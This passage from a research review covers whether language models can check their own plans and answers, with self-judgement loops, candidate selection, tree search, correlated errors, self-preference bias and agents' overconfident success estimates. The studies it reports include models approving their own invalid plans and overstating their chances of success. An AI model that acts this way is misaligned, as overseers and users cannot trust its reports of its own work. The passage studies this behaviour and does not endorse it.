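| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | – | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (moving through locked rooms), harder problems | 39.7% | 43.5% | – | 52.3% |

On ordinary Blocksworld, self-judgement with voting came within about two points of a perfect checker. On Mystery Blocksworld, both methods scored the same, at under 40%, so the remaining failures came from planning rather than judging.

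The judging prompt has the model write out the state after each action, which keeps each check small. To decide whether the hand can pick up block B, the model needs only the state it has just written, whereas a judge that reads the whole plan at once has to track every earlier move. To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Bohnet and colleagues removed the parts one after another and tested the model on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The first attempt solved about 56% of these.

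| Judging prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 79.5% |
| Without the definition of the actions | 74.4% |
| Also without the three steps for checking an action | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% |

The removals are cumulative, so the 57.5% does not show the effect of the last instruction alone. The largest single drop, about ten points, came from removing the three steps. The shortest prompt still told the model to reason in writing, but nearly all of the benefit was gone, so asking a judge to think carefully apparently does not replace telling it what to check. Adding eight worked examples of checking raised the result only from 79.5% to 79.7%.

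Temperature made little difference. The loop solved 79.5% of the problems at temperature 0, 76.1% at 0.2 and 78.2% at 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and there is no steady trend. Bohnet and colleagues list a single temperature for each run, so the test can't separate randomness in the planning from randomness in the judging. It also didn't cover temperatures above 0.5.

Most of the remaining errors were false positives, as with GPT-4, and false negatives were very rare. A perfect checker would have raised the result on these larger problems to about 93%, so the loop failed on roughly 13 problems in every 100 because of the judge's mistakes. Voting recovered about five of them. Two votes did as well as five (84.5% and 84.6%), probably because a tie counted as a rejection, so with two votes a single vote against a plan was enough to send it back.

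### How far the prompts explain the disagreement

Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the judging prompts from Stechly and colleagues. Self-judgement raised success only from 18.5% to 19.2% when the problems were in ordinary English and the judge answered in a fixed format, but from 39.2% to 65.0% when the problems were in PDDL and the judge reasoned first. Depending on the setup, a researcher testing this one model could have concluded that self-judgement barely helps or that it helps a lot.

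Prompts are only part of the explanation, though, because Stechly and colleagues had also asked GPT-4 to reason before each verdict. On the Game of 24, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 87% to 99%, and the loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%, but the judge produced 17 times as much output. On Blocksworld, the false positive rate fell from 18.6% to 7.6%, but the false negative rate rose from 15.5% to 23.9%, and the loop solved 53% of the problems instead of 55%. Written reasoning helps only if the model gets the individual steps right, and GPT-4 was better at arithmetic than at keeping track of blocks.

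Newer models gained more. In the tests by Bohnet and colleagues, self-judgement raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Blocksworld from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, gained nothing on Blocksworld and a little on Logistics.

These gains probably overstate the value of self-judgement. The planning prompt told the model to give only the plan, so the single-attempt baseline involved no written reasoning. The loop, however, let the model reason at length in its criticism and use that reasoning in the next plan. In a simple test world called Movie, self-judgement raised success from 3.8% to 100%, but an earlier study had also reached 100% just by having a model reason before it planned. In another, called Ferry, reasoning first reached 95% and self-judgement 62%. In a satellite-scheduling world, though, self-judgement reached 91% and reasoning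 first 50%, so judging does seem to add something beyond the reasoning.

### Reasoning models as plan checkers

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, so such a model may well go through a plan step by step without being told to. An early test, *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), covered 13 planning worlds. It took correct plans from conventional planning software and spoiled some of them, for example by inserting an impossible action or changing the ending so that the plan missed the goal. On yes-no questions about these plans, GPT-4o was right 61.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, was right 90.0% of the time.

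When the question offered four options, so that the model had to identify what kind of fault a plan had, if any, o1-preview's accuracy fell to 63% and GPT-4o's to 54%. Guessing would give 25%, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the yes-no ones, but they suggest that o1-preview, like GPT-4 before it, was better at noticing that a plan had a fault than at identifying the kind of fault.

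*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer options with open-ended questions and used programs to grade the replies. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on these questions. With its reasoning mode on, the medium-sized Qwen3.5-27B answered 93.1% of the plan-validation questions correctly.

The same model did badly on other planning questions. It listed the actions available in a given state correctly only 39% of the time, and correctly answered 7% of the questions about which actions could ever become possible. Huang and colleagues analysed these patterns statistically across several models and found that two separate abilities explain them best. One is following actions from state to state, which improves as models get larger and reason for longer. The other is surveying everything that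 could or could not happen, which barely improves. Plan checking depends mainly on following actions, so it should improve as models do.

The study also found that models' internal activity sometimes contains more accurate information about an answer's validity than their stated verdicts do. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. Averaged over Qwen3.5 models of several sizes, the probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' stated verdicts were right 50% of the time.

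A checker that is 93% accurate is useful, but how useful depends on how often the planner is right. Suppose the checker approves 93% of correct plans and 7% of wrong ones. If the planner is right 40% of the time, 90% of the approved plans are correct. If it is right 10% of the time, only 60% are. The real figures may be lower, because the benchmark used plans from planning software and deliberately spoiled copies of those plans. GPT-4 was worse at catching its own wrong plans than most of the constructed ones, and a reasoning model may be too.

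Planners have improved too, so judges have fewer bad plans to catch on the old tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, with no outside help, solved about 97% of problems on average across four test sets that include Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had solved 4%. If a judge with GPT-4's error rates checked plans from a planner that accurate, more than 99% of the plans it approved would be correct, and it would mostly do harm by rejecting good plans.

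Everyday planning is still much harder. *DeepPlanning* (2026) asks models for travel plans and checks the plans with code. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, scored 88.5% on common-sense requirements such as opening hours and 83.3% on the traveller's personal requirements. Only 35% of its plans were entirely correct, so a judge would have many flawed plans to catch.

### What remains of the early pessimism

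Later results contradict the claim that models are no better at checking plans than at writing them. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 36 points on Blocksworld by checking its own work, and reasoning models check plans even more accurately. But in most of the loop experiments, a sound verifier still did better than self-judgement, usually by more than the margin of error.

A model also gains little from reviewing its own work if it has no new information. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested agents that carry out a plan one action at a time, where a single impossible action ends the attempt. In one design, a second request to the same model reviewed every action before the agent took it. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the current state of the world.

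| Model | No reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% |

Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with a reviewer and 67% without one. The reviewer's objections also counted towards the agent's move limit, and 15% of attempts ran out of moves, compared with under 1% without a reviewer. Each figure comes from a single run on 40 solvable problems, which is too few to show that the reviewer does harm, and the researchers chose older models without built-in reasoning. The results are still evidence against adding a reviewer that has no access to new information.

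The most worrying failure is still that models rarely recognise impossible goals. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten tasks that no plan could solve, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck had gone. Across all their designs, the models recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, and in none of the 40 attempts with a reviewer. They almost never called a solvable task impossible. The researchers also cite an earlier test in which o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

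This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that surveying all the possibilities is the ability that hardly improves. A judge can reject a bad plan by finding one broken step, but it has to rule out every route to the goal before concluding that no plan exists. A loop that can't reach that conclusion will keep generating plans for an impossible trip until the judge approves one by mistake or the rounds run out. None of these tests covers the strongest models of December 2026, which may do better.

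### Letting outside checkers decide

Stechly and colleagues recommend a design called LLM-Modulo, in which the model proposes plans and external checkers accept or reject them. In the San Francisco example, one program would add up the prices and compare the total with the $400 budget, and another would compare the arrival time with the time of the meeting. If the plan failed either check, that program's message would go back to the model, which would write a new plan. The agent would book a trip only after the plan had passed every check.

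If the checkers are sound and cover everything that matters, f is zero, and the formula gives 100% however bad the planner is. A weak planner then causes delays instead of bad bookings. Failures also become visible. In the 2023 experiment, the loop with VAL failed on 12 problems and each time ended without an approved plan, which the agent could have used as a signal not to act. When GPT-4 judged its own plans, it approved an invalid plan in 38 of the 45 failures.

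Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues similarly recommend using a sound validator to block impossible actions by agents that act as they go. They leave open whether the agents would then recover or just propose another impossible action.

Many real tasks, however, have no sound verifier. Bohnet and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume one for most planning tasks of interest, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) say much the same of real-world applications in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model assigns university classes to rooms, and a short program can check that no room is double-booked or too small. In another, the model writes a workout plan for a particular person and learns how well the plan suits them only from their feedback after each session.

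Many tasks fall between these, with some requirements that code can check and others that it can't, which is why Stechly and colleagues expect real systems to combine several partial checkers. DeepPlanning shows that code can check many parts of a travel plan, with 21 checks that cover matters such as costs, opening hours and the variety of activities. But DeepPlanning generates the traveller's personal requirements itself, in a form that software can turn into code. A real traveller might write "somewhere quiet, not too far from the office", and somebody has to decide what that means before a program can check it.

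If the model writes the checker, the result still depends on the model's own understanding of the problem. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write programs to work through the planning questions. On plan validation, the programs got 55% right, compared with 93% when the model reasoned in words. Most of the failures they examined came from programs that described the problem wrongly or explored it incorrectly. Even a sound verifier guarantees only that a plan fits the description it was given, so someone still has to check that the description is accurate.

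Code that catches only some bad plans can still make self-judgement more reliable by removing those plans before the model judges the rest. Suppose 35% of an agent's trip plans work, and code catches half of the bad ones because they break the budget or the timetable. Good plans then make up 52% of those left. If the model judged these with GPT-4's 2024 error rates, about 83% of the plans it approved would work, compared with 71% without the code. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the model is equally good at spotting the remaining faults, and the faults that code can't catch tend to be the hardest to define.

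## Letting the model choose the best of its own candidates

An agent that has collected three trip plans only has to pick the best one, rather than judge each one separately. That may be easier, because the model can focus on the differences between the plans. But a model that keeps making the same mistake may pick the plan that contains it.

### Measuring what the choice adds

An agent that can't judge its candidates can still pick one at random, which is as good on average as asking for a single plan. At the other extreme is oracle selection, which picks the best candidate with knowledge of the true scores. When plans are simply right or wrong, its accuracy equals the coverage. The generation-verification gap is the improvement over random choice, and selection efficiency is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieves:

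gap = selected − random
efficiency = (selected − random) / (oracle − random)

Suppose an agent handles 100 trip requests and writes three plans for each. A plan chosen at random works for 40 of the requests, and at least one of the three works for 70. The plan that the model picks works for 52, so for 18 requests it picks a failing plan when a working one was available. The gap between the model's choice and a random choice is 12 points, out of a possible improvement (the headroom) of 30 points, which gives a selection efficiency of 40%.

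A second agent has a better planner. A random plan works for 80 requests, at least one candidate works for 85, and the model's pick works for 84. The gap is only 4 points, but efficiency is 80%, because the model gained 4 of the 5 points available. The gap is the better measure of whether choosing was worth the extra computation, and efficiency is the better measure of how well the model judges plans. Both are negative if the model chooses worse than chance.

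### Tests from 2024

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models choose among their own answers better than chance. They had models from the Llama, Mixtral, Phi and GPT families answer each question several times at a temperature of 0.7, then showed each model its own answers and asked for the best one. For comparison, they scored an answer drawn at random from the same set. The questions covered school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), trivia, common misconceptions and open-ended instructions.

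In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random one. The strongest models did slightly better than random choice on nearly every task. GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.6% with random choices and 94.3% with its own in mathematics, and rose from 79.9% to 80.1% in trivia. Some weaker models did worse than random choice. The chat version of Llama 2 70B fell from 42.5% to 36.6% in mathematics, and the smallest Llama 2 fell from 37.1% to 20.2% in trivia.

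The small gap in these results doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged poorly. The main comparison leaves out oracle selection, so the candidates could also have been much alike. GPT-4 Turbo had at most 6.4 points to gain in mathematics. In a more informative experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, so that a question about a person might have a city among its options. The models then chose far better than chance. They could do the task when the wrong answers were obviously wrong, but they had already found their own wrong answers plausible when they generated them.

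*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defined the generation-verification gap and measured it across model sizes. The study used Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and checked each answer once. The gap was the accuracy of the answers that passed minus the accuracy of all the answers, so it measures the gain from picking at random among the approved answers.

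They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the distance to a perfect score. Unlike selection efficiency, this measure counts against the judge even when no candidate is correct. On GSM8K, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to train the model, provided the model reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10. The ordinary gap showed no such trend. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to gain, and its remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

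The results also depended on the method of checking. When the researchers used the probability that the model would label an answer "Correct", some medium-sized models, including Llama 3 8B, gained nothing or lost accuracy. All the medium and large models gained accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning. The methods caught different errors. Qwen2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three methods alone and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

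Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers and found that the gain from checking rose with a stronger judge and fell with a stronger generator. If a model improves at both tasks, its gain from judging its own answers may therefore change little.

The gap also depended on the task. Qwen2 72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly and gained less than one percentage point from checking, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen2 models gained practically nothing. A finished Sudoku is easy to check, but only for a model that can carry out the steps. Likewise, in a trip plan, adding up the prices again may reveal an error, but asking again whether the hostel accepts late arrivals probably won't.

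### How many correct answers a newer model passes over

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured how much accuracy newer models lose by choosing imperfectly among their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each of 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose whole-number answers are easy to grade. At least one answer was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model selected a correct one on only 41.9%. Jain calculates that it recovered 36% of the headroom, the gap between random and perfect choice. This implies that random choice would have been right about 35% of the time, so the model's judgement added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 20. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of its headroom.

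GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among its candidates for 47 of the 86 problems and chose one for 36, so it passed over a correct answer 11 times. That is enough to show that self-judgement missed a good share of the available correct answers on this test, but not to support every conclusion Jain draws. Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge from another developer raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or three problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems. A fresh set of eight answers could easily shift the result by that much, though the direction of the changes agrees with the larger experiments of Song and colleagues.

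Jain also argues that the loss grows as models become more capable, because the stronger of the two generators left more correct answers unselected. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend. A growing loss is also compatible with an improving judge, since a better generator can offer more to gain from selection, and the judge can recover a larger share of that gain while still missing a larger number of correct answers.

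Majority voting did not close the gap either. Jain attributes this to the variety of the answers, since voting works only when the correct answer appears more often than any wrong one.

### Four ways to choose

| Method | What the judge reads | Requests for eight candidates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate | One candidate at a time | 8 | Many candidates get the same score |
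| Knockout of paired comparisons | Two candidates | 7, or 14 if it sees both orders | One bad comparison can eliminate the best candidate |
| Choice from a list | All the candidates | 1 | The judge has to keep track of a long prompt |
| Majority vote | Nothing | 0 | The most common answer can be wrong |

Majority voting works well when the answer is a number but badly when it is a plan, because two good itineraries rarely match. An agent could hold a vote on one part of the plan, such as the flight, but this selects the flight the model proposes most often. If three of eight plans use the flight landing at 1.40 and only two use the morning flight that leaves enough time, the vote selects the 1.40 flight, which lands too late.

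A model that scores its candidates may give them all the same score. Song and colleagues found that 10 out of 10 was the most common score for every model they tested, so an agent may have to break ties at random. Choosing from a list avoids ties. Jiang and colleagues used a list in their main experiments, but found little difference when the model scored each answer separately instead.

The argument for comparing plans in pairs is that the model needs no fixed standard. It may only have to notice that one timetable puts two classes in the same room, whereas judging a single timetable means finding out whether anything is wrong with it. Li and colleagues tested both methods, asking models to judge whether some plans were feasible and to rank others. On the smallest university timetables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged feasibility correctly 57% of the time and ordered pairs of plans correctly 75%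 of the time. GPT-4o scored 58% on feasibility and 51% on pairs.

Li and colleagues conclude that models are much better at comparing plans than at writing them or judging whether a single plan is valid. That is true of Claude on timetables, but their results for trips are much weaker. On trip plans, half of which were valid, GPT-4o was right in 46% of its verdicts on single plans and 55% of its comparisons. Random guessing would score 50% on either task. The candidate timetables were also partial copies of a correct one with random changes, not plans the model had written. Such changes are probably easier to spot than a model's own plausible errors.

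In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (November 2026), Guan and Du had a model write eight answers to each problem and then judge them in a knockout tournament. In each match, the model compared two answers on five criteria, such as logical soundness or knowledge of the subject. It judged each criterion twice, with the answers in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. If the two verdicts on a criterion disagreed, the program decided that vote at random. The answer with more votes went through to the next round.

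They compared this with a majority vote and with a method in which the judge approved or rejected each answer on the same five criteria and the answer with the most approvals won. The table gives the percentage of correct selections when the same model wrote and judged the answers. In the chess test, the model had to complete a game's last move legally. Like checking a Blocksworld plan, this requires the model to track a changing state. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard questions from many subjects.

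| Model and test | Majority vote | Most approvals | Knockout by criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, AIME | 53.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, HMMT | 25.8% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.0% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, legal chess moves | 43.7% | 49.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME | 88.0% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HMMT | 37.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
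| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, legal chess moves | 62.7% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The knockout won every time, though some margins were tiny. With Gemini, its lead over the majority vote was one problem out of 93 on HMMT and ten points on 300 chess problems. The chess result is much more convincing.

The benefit came from telling the judge what to compare, not from comparison alone. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the answers and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. On AIME, the knockout by criterion reached 82.7% and counting approvals reached 78.0%. When the judge was asked only which solution was better, the knockout reached 69.3%, not much above the 66.0% of a majority vote, even though the judge still answered five questions per match. The yes-or-no plan checks of Bohnet and colleagues similarly depended on detailed instructions.

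GPT-5-mini's success as a judge of GPT-5.2 doesn't contradict Jain's finding that a weaker judge does harm compared with self-selection. Guan and Du compared GPT-5-mini's judging with majority voting and other uses of the same small judge, but they didn't test whether GPT-5.2 would have chosen better among its own answers.

Written criteria are also useful in planning because a traveller can add one. When Guan and Du added a criterion for brevity and gave it three votes, the selected AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and accuracy on the two mathematics tests never fell by more than three problems. A trip planner could give extra weight to a quiet hostel in the same way, without writing new plans. But the knockout can use about four times as much input text as counting approvals, because each request contains two candidates and the judge sees each pair twice. Its rounds also have to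 run one after another.

### When the correct candidate is rare

A knockout between eight candidates has three rounds. Suppose the judge prefers the correct candidate in a mixed pair with probability q. If only one candidate is correct, it has to win three matches, so its chance of selection is q³. With q at 0.8, this is 51%, compared with 12.5% for random choice. If four of the eight are correct and the pairings are random, the chance that a correct candidate wins rises to 92%, partly because a match between two correct candidates always sends a correct one through.

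In Guan and Du's tests, the judges preferred the correct answer in 78% to 92% of pairs that contained one correct and one wrong answer, so the example is realistic. It shows why letting the model choose helps least on hard requests, where an agent most needs the help. On easy requests, most candidates work, so almost any method finds a good one. On hard requests, sampling more candidates may produce a single correct one, but the judge then has to prefer it every time it is compared with a wrong one. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the chance of picking that single correct candidate from 51% to 73%.

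The calculation treats the matches as independent. If the judge rejects the correct plan because it misunderstands something about the task, it will probably make the same mistake in every round.

### How accurate a judge must be before search pays

The methods described so far choose between finished candidates. In a tree search such as Tree of Thoughts, the agent also judges partial plans, so one misjudgement can eliminate every good plan that builds on the rejected one.

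Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate the judge has to be. An older open-weight model, CodeLlama 13B, wrote database queries and short programs for mathematics problems. The agent ranked complete candidates, revised them for up to ten rounds, or built them piece by piece with tree search. To control the judge's accuracy, the researchers simulated a judge that gave the true score except in a chosen share of cases, where it gave the reverse.

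When the judge's accuracy was 80% or less, tree search did worse than both ranking and repeated revision. It began to outperform them at about 90%. Repeated revision usually did no better than ranking until the judge was perfect. For database queries, all three methods beat a single greedy attempt only once the judge's accuracy reached about 80%.

Real judges mostly fell short. The researchers gave each judge pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often it scored the correct one higher.

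| Judge | Spider (database queries) | Bird (harder queries) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B, judging its own work | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| The same, after running the programs | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| The same, after running the programs | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

When CodeLlama judged its own Spider queries, letting it choose among them made the results worse. A single greedy attempt succeeded 62.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% for ranking, 55.5% for tree search and 51.7% for repeated revision. In mathematics, repeated revision succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a greedy attempt. The model had started to replace its programs with written explanations, and it scored these highly because they shared words with the question.

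The largest improvement came from running the queries. Chen and colleagues examined 50 mistakes and found that in half of them the judge had preferred a query that would not run. Once the agent rejected such queries automatically and showed the judge the output of the rest, the score for ranking with CodeLlama as its own judge rose to 65.5% on Spider. A trip planner could similarly look up whether the flight exists and has seats before asking which plan is better.

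Even with this help, tree search was never significantly better than ranking, and it was at least 10 to 20 times slower. On Bird, CodeLlama took about five minutes per question with tree search and 17 seconds with ranking. Repeated revision sometimes replaced a correct query with a wrong one that scored higher. This happened in 15 of the 37 Spider questions that ranking solved and repeated revision did not.

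Tree of Thoughts did much better on the Game of 24, but its judge had the easier task of deciding whether a few remaining numbers could still make 24. The 90% threshold also comes from one weak generator and one way of searching, so it isn't universal. Newer judges are close to it on some tasks, scoring 78% to 92% in Guan and Du's tests. A developer can measure how well a judge works for a particular agent by collecting pairs of good and bad plans the agent has written and counting how often the judge prefers the good one.

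### When the judge shares the planner's mistakes

Suppose a model wrongly estimates that the journey from the airport to the meeting takes ten minutes. It will write a plan with the flight that lands at 1.40, which is too late, and when asked to judge the plan, it will accept the timing. It may even rank this plan above the correct one because the flight is cheaper. The reasoning is sound in both steps, but both rely on the same wrong estimate.

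Asking the same judge again does little to correct such an error. In Guan and Du's AIME test with GPT-5.2, asking for five general comparisons per match instead of one raised accuracy only from 66.7% to 69.3%. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Taking a majority over up to 16 quick judgements made no meaningful difference, while letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100.

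*Hard2Verify* also tested how well strong models judge their own mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs and solutions for recent olympiad problems, and human experts graded each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The models then judged the same steps. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 83% and Claude 71%. Claude called nearly every step correct, a fault typical of the weaker models in the study.

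Gemini approved 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so some of them must have been hard for any reader to spot. Gemini's results therefore can't be explained only by a tendency to overlook its own mistakes. Both GPT-5 and Gemini caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude, the weakest solver of the three.

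Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps each model solved correctly with the share it judged correctly. The judging score was higher on nearly every problem, and they conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. The comparison favours judging, because a model that approved all of its own steps would get the same score for judging as for solving. To score higher at judging, though, a model has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones, so the result is still evidence that these models can usefully criticise their own proofs. It supports a more optimistic view than the experiments of 2024 did.

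Handing the choice to another model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and finds that this is more common between accurate models and between models from the same developer. If two judges each miss 20% of bad plans, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but the second judge will catch no additional bad plans if it misses the same ones as the first.

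A different kind of judge is not necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised models built to make grading decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even when set to a high reasoning effort. Shared errors are also hard to detect from the verdicts alone, since two judges that agree on a plan may both be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating accuracy without known answers typically assume that models err independently, so they become unreliable when models make the same errors.

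### Favouritism or better work

Researchers have often found that models prefer their own answers to those of other models, which may reflect bias, better answers or both. If a model's answers are better than a rival's in 70% of cases, a fair judge should choose them 70% of the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates the two explanations by using questions with known answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Models showed the harmful kind of preference, for their own wrong answers, mainly on questions they were poor at solving. For writing with no single correct answer, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own work with reference judgements of that work's quality.

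Even a preference for one's own wrong answer doesn't prove favouritism. A model that got a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it poorly, and might choose any plausible wrong answer. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one from another model, then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and measured again. Only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second can be favouritism.

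Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems a 31% chance of winning, and other models' wrong answers about 36%. GPT-4 also judged other models' inferior news summaries more leniently than its own.

Some larger models did show a real bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it preferred similar wrong answers from other models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 23 points. These figures are based on 50 and 58 questions, and all the models tested are much less capable than those of December 2026. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning reduces the harmful preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found an inconsistent effect when they applied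 their control, and reasoning appeared to increase the bias in the Qwen models.

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias its judgement. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know the source, but that labelling a choice as the judge's own raised the choice's score, whoever had made it.

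Favouritism of this kind matters when an agent chooses among candidates from several models, or when an inflated score lifts a bad plan above an acceptance threshold. It can't explain why an agent picks the wrong plan from a set it wrote entirely itself, since every candidate has the same author, but a related bias could affect that choice. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. If judges favour predictable text in general, a model choosing among its own plans will tend to pick the most typical one, which contains the usual mistake when the request is one the model usually gets wrong.

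## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

An agent that has picked the best of three trip plans still needs to know how likely that plan is to work before booking it, since all three may fail. The simplest way to estimate this is to ask the model for a percentage, but its answer is usually much too high. A developer with records of past results can correct for this, but the correction helps little if the model gives the same high figure for tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail.

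### What the percentage should mean

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the target as

P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

IS stands for "I succeed", M is the model, t is the task and I is the information available at the time of asking. The probability is that of completing the whole task, not just the next step. A trip planner may be right to start by searching for flights and still have only a 30% chance of getting the traveller to the meeting. The correct figure also changes as the agent learns more. It might be 40% before the search and close to zero once the agent finds that the last suitable flight has sold out. The 40% would still have been a fair estimate at the time.

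We can therefore grade a set of estimates but not a single one. Suppose an agent attempts five trips and two succeed. The table compares its estimates with two alternatives.

| | Outcome | Agent's estimate | 40 points lower | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | Works | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Trip 2 | Fails | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Trip 3 | Works | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Trip 4 | Fails | 70% | 30% | 40% |
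| Trip 5 | Fails | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It groups similar estimates together, usually in ten equal bands, and compares each group's average estimate with its success rate:

ECE = sum over groups of (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − average estimate_b|

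Here n_b is the number of estimates in group b and N is the total number of estimates. The agent gave two trips a 90% chance of success and one succeeded, a gap of 40 points. The one trip it gave 80% succeeded, a gap of 20 points, and both trips it gave 70% failed, a gap of 70 points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 48 points, or 0.48.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the estimate p and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

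Brier = (1/N) × sum of (p_i − y_i)²

Trip 1 adds only 0.01 to the sum, while trip 2 adds 0.81 because the agent was just as confident but wrong. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The five trips make six pairs of one success and one failure. The agent orders four pairs correctly and ties one, so its AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

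Lowering every estimate by 40 points halves the ECE but doesn't change the AUROC, because the estimates stay in the same order. The constant guess has a perfect ECE but can't separate the trips that succeed from those that fail. The Brier score depends on both calibration and this ability to separate trips, so the lowered estimates score better than the constant guess. A constant guess equal to the success rate p always has a Brier score of p(1 − p). An agent with a worse score than that would have done better to give its average success rate for every task.

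### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In this benchmark, an agent has to change real software and succeeds if the change passes tests. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code and its history but couldn't edit or run anything.

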